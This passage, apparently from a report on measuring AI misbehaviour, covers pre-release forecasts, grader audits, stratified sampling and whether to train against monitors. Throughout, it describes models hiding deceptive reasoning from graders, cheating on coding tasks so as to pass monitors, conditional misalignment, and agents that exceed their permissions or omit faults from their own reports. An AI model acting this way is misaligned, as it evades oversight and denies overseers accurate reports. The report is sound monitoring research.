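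Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and statistical tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them after it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the alternatives. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts changed at each stage, from 0.13 to 0.006 and finally 0.047. Because they made the last correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't present that result as confirmation.

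There have been few chances to test the audit step, because the researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in this period, calculator hacking. Run on older data, the audit would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1. The researchers found no significant new kinds in real conversations with GPT-5.4, but this assumes that their audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

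### How much do the results prove?

The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so any errors they make in both will not show up in the comparison. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 500 of every 100,000 turns, and the grader catches one case in five. The grader will flag 100 turns per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use. The forecast will look perfect although the true rate is five times as high. For misbehaviour such as deception, the graders also read the model's reasoning. If a model learned to hide its intentions there, they would miss the deception both before and after release.

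False positives can make the predictions look more accurate. Each kind of misbehaviour has its own grading instructions. If the instructions for one category lead a grader to flag 200 harmless turns in every 100,000, that category will have a high measured rate in both the simulation and real use, which raises the correlation. Reading a random sample of turns from both sources could reveal these errors. Until someone does this, the study shows only that OpenAI can predict how often its graders will flag turns, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

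The correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. Any method that predicts that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts instead, without any simulation, gives a correlation of 0.87.

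A developer is usually more interested in how misbehaviour will change from one model to the next. In the same figures, the correlation between the predicted and actual change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is only about 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.71. Excluding one category, calculator hacking, raises the correlation to 0.73.

The 92% figure also needs care, because it covers only rates that turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. Across all 27 comparisons with Challenging Prompts, large and small changes alike, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism, where its failure rate was always zero, so it could not predict any change. Of the 10 large changes outside extremism, the simulation predicted 9 correctly and Challenging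 Prompts 7. This still favours the simulation, but the sample is small.

The comparison also can't show that lower evaluation awareness made the forecasts better. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations too, and the researchers did not measure how often models recognise them as tests. The simulation's advantage may come entirely from its representative sample.

### Where the errors came from

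A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new responses in real conversations that users had with it and with GPT-5.2. If its new responses in its own conversations differ from its original ones, the environment must be the cause, because the conversations are the same. If its new responses differ between the two sets of conversations, the cause is the change in users' conversations.

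The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this but have not yet published a forecast that tests the improvement against real use.

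Changes in traffic still matter. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but even those can't represent what people will ask a new model that can do things earlier ones could not.

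The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and online services, and letting an untested agent use the real ones could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. A third model then tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model didn't have the additional information, this figure was 11.6%.

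This is promising for the company with the coding agent. But a test with realistic-looking transcripts can still misestimate how often the new agent will overstep, particularly if that agent does something the old one never tried. The study forecasts how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent but doesn't compare those forecasts with the model's actual behaviour after release.

### Can outsiders make or check such forecasts?

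The main results depend on conversations that only OpenAI has, and all the study's authors worked there. To find out how well outsiders could forecast, they repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

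Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the graders judged misbehaviour such as deception without seeing the reasoning, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

Public data from ChatGPT conversations may work less well for other companies' models. If an outsider replays these conversations with Claude, the earlier responses will still be in ChatGPT's style. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it, and that rewriting up to the last nine messages does not remove this effect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

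Outsiders can also test the finished product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven chatbot systems through their public websites and through the API, which most benchmarks use. The questions came from nine benchmarks, including tests of social bias and sycophancy. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

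Wang and colleagues tried to remove the gap by changing the API's instructions and settings, but this did not work reliably. A test through the API can therefore give the wrong result for a chatbot even when the questions are the same. The study used benchmark questions rather than real users' requests, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots misbehave in practice. The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers on their websites, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

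## How should a measure be chosen for a given decision?

A company can choose a measure in six steps, starting from the decision it has to make:

1. State the decision and the result that would change it.
2. Define the construct, including the denominator.
3. List the proxies that could stand in for it.
4. Trace how each record comes about.
5. Name the likely direction of each proxy's error.
6. Ask whether an error of that kind and size would change the decision.

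### The decision and the construct

Suppose the company with the coding agent is deciding whether to require a person to approve every file change. Approval slows customers down, so the company will require it only if the agent oversteps in more than 0.05% of tasks. Few measures come with a threshold like this. Rismani and colleagues found little documentation of which thresholds should lead developers to change a design or deployment decision.

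*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a template for the construct, which asks how many events of a given type occur per period among a given group of subjects with a given opportunity for harm. Using this template, the company would count the tasks from customers each month in which the agent changes, opens or deletes something without authorisation. If a search of the records finds many partial matches and few full ones, the question may be too narrow.

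The definition also limits which proxies can work. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that intent depends on more than the transcript, because one agent may fail a test by mistake and another on purpose. A grader that reads transcripts is therefore better suited to counting unauthorised changes than attempts to deceive.

### Would the error change the decision?

One of the company's four candidate proxies is its incident log, which contains 50 reports for the month. The log undercounts oversteps because users report only some of them. An undercount can show that an agent has exceeded a limit, but it can't show that the agent has stayed within one. If the log had contained 600 genuine reports, it would have shown that the agent had exceeded its limit, and the company wouldn't have needed another proxy.

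The grader's raw rate of 1.089% overestimates the true rate, because false alarms outnumber real oversteps. An overestimate can show that an agent is within a limit when it is below that limit. Here the raw rate is far above the limit of 0.05%, so it can't show whether the agent is within it.

A test before release and the agent's own admissions could each overestimate or underestimate harmful behaviour. None of the four measures is a sufficient basis for the decision as it stands, but the company can check the grader's flags by hand.

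Sometimes a proxy's error matters less than uncertainty about something else. In a purely illustrative calculation, Yu and colleagues estimate how much a medium-sized chatbot platform might owe each year for copyright infringement. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of requests that try to provoke such failures (1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, but it rises to about $1.25 million if damages are at the high end of their range, $2.9 million per case. A platform budgeting for these claims would learn more from better evidence on damages than from a more precise benchmark.

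### Comparing the proxies

The table compares the four proxies for each use of a measure.

| Proxy | Level | Change | Ranking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Poor, because systems omit some acts and may invent others | Usable only if the system's readiness to admit faults stays the same | Poor, because that readiness differs between systems | Useful for individual tasks, if someone checks the admissions |
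| Incident logs | Too low, often by an unknown factor | Good if use is known and the share of events reported is stable | Poor, because users and monitoring differ | Good for harms that people notice |
| Grader flags on real use | Good after an audit, but usually too high without one if the act is rare | Good if the false-positive rate is stable | Needs human labels for each system | Limited to what the grader's instructions cover |
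| Tests before release | Poor unless the tasks and conditions match real use | Useful if both versions take the same test and react to it alike | Useful for the conditions tested | Good for dangerous situations that evaluators think to stage |

### Auditing the coding agent's flags

If engineers read a random 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged tasks, they should find about 83 real oversteps, because 900 of the flags are correct. Scaling up to all the flagged tasks gives an estimate of about 900, with a 95% confidence interval from 730 to 1,080. Even 730 oversteps would be 0.073% of the month's tasks, above the 0.05% limit. The company can introduce approval without reading any unflagged tasks, because oversteps that the grader missed could only raise the rate.

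If the limit were higher, the 100 oversteps missed among the 989,110 unflagged tasks would matter. Engineers who read a random 10,000 of those tasks should find about one overstep, and have a 36% chance of finding none. If they found none, the 95% upper confidence bound on missed oversteps would still be about 300 (3/10,000 × 989,110).

Suppose the limit were 0.12%, or 1,200 oversteps. Even if the engineers read every flagged task and confirmed exactly 900 oversteps, they would still have to show that the grader had missed fewer than 300. Finding none in 10,000 unflagged tasks would barely show that, but they would probably find at least one.

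The two parts of the audit also take very different amounts of time. If each task takes five minutes to read, reading the 1,000 flagged tasks takes 83 hours and finds about one overstep an hour. Reading the 10,000 unflagged tasks takes 833 hours and finds about one in total. The company should therefore read the flagged tasks first and read the rest only if the decision is still open.

These figures assume that the engineers make no mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) plans an audit of test transcripts that allows for violations the checker misses. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, people who catch 80% of violations must check about 75 transcripts and find none, while an AI scanner that catches 50% must check about 120. Both figures equal 3 divided by the product of the violation rate and the share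 of violations caught. If the company's engineers catch 80% of oversteps, finding none in 10,000 unflagged tasks would allow about 370 missed cases instead of 300.

False alarms by the engineers would do more damage. If they labelled one harmless task in 1,000 as an overstep, they would report ten false cases for every real one among the unflagged tasks. A second engineer should therefore check every apparent overstep.

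#### How to divide the reading

An audit like this uses a stratified sample, dividing the tasks into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate. To estimate the total, the company has to weight each task the engineers read by the number of tasks it represents, which is about 11 for a flagged task and about 99 for an unflagged one. Without these weights, the company would estimate a rate of 0.76% (84 oversteps in 11,000 tasks), nearly eight times the true rate.

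The weighted estimate of 1,000 oversteps has a standard error of about 134. Simple random sampling would give a standard error of about 300 with 11,000 tasks, and would need about 52,000 tasks to match the stratified sample.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the formula for the most precise division of a fixed budget:

sample from a stratum = total sample × (W × S) / (sum of W × S over all strata)

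W is the stratum's share of all cases, and S is the standard deviation within that stratum. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) links this kind of allocation to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. For the coding agent, the formula gives about 2,550 flagged and 8,450 unflagged tasks, which lowers the standard error from 134 to about 120.

The formula is hard to apply because the company has to know the standard deviations before it samples. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* suggests estimating them from a small first sample and then allocating the rest, but warns that this can give a poor allocation. The allocation can be especially poor when the acts are rare. A first sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks has a 90% chance of containing no oversteps. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation will be zero, and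 the formula will assign no further reading to the unflagged tasks, which are the only ones where missed oversteps can occur. The company should therefore set a minimum sample size for every stratum. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest, where even content without a risk score has some chance of being selected.

The company could also divide the unflagged tasks by kind. If the grader misses 10% of oversteps in every kind of task, 91 of the 100 missed cases are in changes to settings and clean-ups of old files, which make up a tenth of the tasks. Reading 5,000 of these and 5,000 routine edits should turn up about five missed oversteps instead of one, and cut the standard error for the number missed from about 99 to about 58. But the worst case would be higher, because finding none in 5,000 routine edits would still allow about 530 missed cases among routine edits alone.

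The best split also depends on the purpose. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) studies forecasting methods that give errors on rare events extra weight in proportion to the events' rarity. With that weighting, the best split no longer depends on how rare the events are, and it is equal if both groups vary equally.

Real cases remain scarce even when the sample is stratified. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, but they struggled to reach the 100 confirmed violations they wanted for estimating a scanner's sensitivity, so their confidence intervals were wide.

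#### Auditing for other decisions

To check whether an update has made the agent safer, the company can repeat the audit of 1,000 flagged tasks. If oversteps halve, the number of flags barely changes, but the number of real oversteps in the audit falls from about 83 to 43, which is unlikely to be chance. This comparison assumes that the grader catches the same share of oversteps before and after the update.

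When a measure suddenly rises, the company should check the labels before it blames the agent. If an alert goes off at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sample and send experts the positive cases that most affect the estimate. They treat unusual rises as suspect until this check is done, because false positives inflate the measured rate of a rare violation.

Finding a new kind of harm requires a different measure. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance, measures how much a reviewer has to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case. For the coding agent, the reviewer would have to inspect about 1,000 tasks in random order, but only about 12 when starting with the flagged ones. However, the flagged tasks mostly contain the kinds of overstep that the grader's instructions describe. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI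 systems* (2026) suggests also looking at runs that hit an error or a limit, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and runs in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The company can't estimate a rate from such a sample unless it knows each task's chance of selection.

### Combining proxies

A second grader helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the company adds another grader with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate. The table shows what happens if the company acts when either grader raises a flag, or only when both do.

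| Rule | Real oversteps flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Either grader, independent errors | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Both graders, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Both graders, half of false alarms shared | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

Accepting a flag from either grader is better for discovery, where missing a case is worse than reading a false alarm. Requiring both graders to flag a task appears to be much better for estimating the level of harmful behaviour, but this depends almost entirely on the graders making independent errors. If each grader also flags half of the other's false alarms, the share of correct flags drops from 89% to 14%. The company would see both graders flag the same 5,805 tasks and might take the agreement as confirmation.

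Mohl and colleagues combined two scanners to find transcripts in which a model had improper access to the answer. The scanner based on GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%, and the one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 95%. Accepting a flag from either raised sensitivity to 75% but lowered specificity to 80%. If the scanners had missed cases independently, together they would have caught about 83%. The shortfall suggests that they tended to miss the same cases, although the confidence interval for the combined sensitivity, 63% to 88%, includes 83%. Averaging the scanners' severity grades and rounding down raised specificity to 96% but cut sensitivity to 39%.

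Human labels can also share errors with a grader. In the final test, Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the scanners' output. This helped them find problems they might have overlooked, but it may also have pulled their judgments towards the scanners' and made the scanners look more accurate. An audit of a grader's error rates should hide the grader's verdicts from the reviewers.

Proxies of different kinds, such as grader flags and records of restored backups, are less likely to fail together. But low agreement between proxies does not prove that they complement each other. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's measured rates of violating content correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, and conclude that their measure picks up what reports miss. Noise in either measure could also explain the weak correlation. The company should examine the tasks on which its proxies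 disagree to find out which one was right.

### Is the source closest to the act the best?

Sellin's principle is that a crime statistic becomes less useful with each official step away from the crime. Applied to AI, it would favour the agent's own account over the developer's log, and the developer's log over a public database. But a closer source is better only if the people or systems producing it have no stronger reason to distort the record.

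Suppose a company's AI agent oversteps its authority 1,000 times a month. The engineers' log captures 90% of these cases, and customers' reports capture 5%. The company then ties the engineers' bonuses to lowering the log's count, and they start to classify borderline cases as authorised. The count falls from 900 to 600 although the agent has not changed, while customers still send in about 50 reports. The log is still better for estimating how many oversteps occur, but customers' reports are now better for judging whether that number has changed.

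The company should prefer the computer's automatic record of file changes to the agent's own summary, as long as the agent can't edit that record. Both can report an overstep equally directly, but the summary comes from the agent whose conduct is being checked.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that tracked something well may stop doing so once people try to improve the measure itself, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Police records in Britain are a well-documented example. A parliamentary committee found strong evidence that police in many areas under-recorded crime, particularly sexual crimes such as rape (UK Parliament, *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics*, 2014). Witnesses told the committee that police had recategorised, downgraded or ignored crimes to meet performance targets, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Are police too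 concerned with performance targets?* Some rape victims had been pressured not to make a formal report.

Misrecording can also harm victims. For example, if an officer records an attempted break-in as criminal damage, the victim may miss out on specialist advice about preventing crime (Essex Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner, *Recording crime correctly matters*).

It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. The criminologist Mike Hough told the committee that police figures overstated the fall in crime, but he suspected that misinterpretation was a bigger cause than dishonesty. He called this a guess, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police accused of fiddling crime figures, again*. Both causes lead to the same error in the figures, but better instructions can reduce misinterpretation, while dishonesty calls for outside checks.

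The committee recommended fewer targets and more checking. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* reports that the committee wanted elected police commissioners to stop setting targets based on police data, and that it criticised the end of regular external audits in 2007. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argues that a small number of targets can still improve performance if managers use them carefully. Civitas' *External examiners* (2014) adds that the committee suggested reviewing other public data that organisations generate themselves and are judged on. AI developers who count their own incidents also generate data on which others judge them.

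The coding company's grader would be easy to exploit. A slightly stricter definition of a flag could lower the number of flags as much as actually halving the oversteps would. If the company wants a target, it should use the audited rate and have the audit done by people whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

Training can turn a measure into a target for a model too, and experiments cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that penalising visible signs of misconduct can hide them. The effect may not always be large. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined a report on OpenAI models whose written reasoning had accidentally been visible to graders during training. The review found moderately strong evidence against a large drop in people's ability to monitor that reasoning.

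### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can use a measure only to check finished models, not to train them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* supports this with an invented example. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, one with goals the developer didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models to pass the test, misaligned models may learn to pass, in which case a passing model still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of models are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass.

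The drawback is that the developer would have to discard most of the models it trains. Only 18% pass, so it would have to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, describes a hypothetical in which each training run costs $10 billion. At that price, the discarded models would cost more than $40 billion on average.

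The reply also disputes that holding a test back always gives a better result. Training on the test may make it useless as a check but also make models more likely to be aligned. In the example, training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to be the better choice. If aligned models were only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passed a held-back test would have about an 18% chance of being aligned, so training would only have to raise the share above 18%. A developer therefore loses more by training on a test that better separates aligned models from misaligned ones.

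Both calculations assume that some ideas work and that one failure reveals little about the next attempt. If all of a developer's ideas share a flaw, repeated attempts will mostly fail, and eventually a misaligned model will pass by luck.

A held-out measure can also become less useful even when the model is not trained against it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The researchers penalised the model when one monitor rated its work as suspicious, then checked whether other monitors could still tell cheating from honest work. In one run against a weak monitor, a stronger monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The stronger monitor still flagged the cheating, but it also rated honest solutions as more suspicious than before. Training against a strong monitor made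 most of the others better at telling cheating from honest work. The results come from one model in one environment, and the samples are small.

Developers should test whether a held-out measure still works after training, for example with planted cases. Checking it several times during training would reveal a decline sooner. But if developers adjust training in response to each check, the measure gradually becomes a target.

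The held-out measures should also cover situations that the training did not. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After this, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when its instructions resembled those for a coding task, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

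*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a middle position, in which developers train on some proxies and keep others for evaluation. The coding company could train its agent on the grader's flags and reserve the engineers' audit and the records of restored backups for evaluation. The company would lose some useful training data, but it could check whether fewer flags meant fewer oversteps.

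### What to disclose

Readers can repeat the six steps for their own decisions only if the publisher of a measure gives them enough information. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the harm, state whose values decide what counts as harmful, list the risks they leave out and record the exact versions of everything they used. They also prefer "observed frequency" to "probability", which readers may take as a forecast for real use. Together with the problems described above, this suggests that a published measure should disclose:

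- the definition of the harmful act, who settled it, and which harms it leaves out
- the denominator, the period, and any users or tasks that the measure excludes
- how cases entered the sample, and the weights for uneven sampling
- the versions, instructions and settings of the system and the grader, with dates
- the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the number of confirmed cases behind them
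- the uncertainty of the result, and the likely direction of any remaining error
- whether the developer used the measure in training or as a target, and who audited it
- any changes since the last published figure

For the coding agent, the central part of such a statement could read: "A grader flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 tasks. Engineers who could not see the flags read 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged tasks, and found that the agent had exceeded its permissions in 83 of the flagged tasks and 1 of the unflagged tasks. We estimate that it exceeded its permissions in 0.10% of all tasks (95% interval roughly 0.08% to 0.15%). We trained the agent on the grader's flags but not on the engineers' labels."
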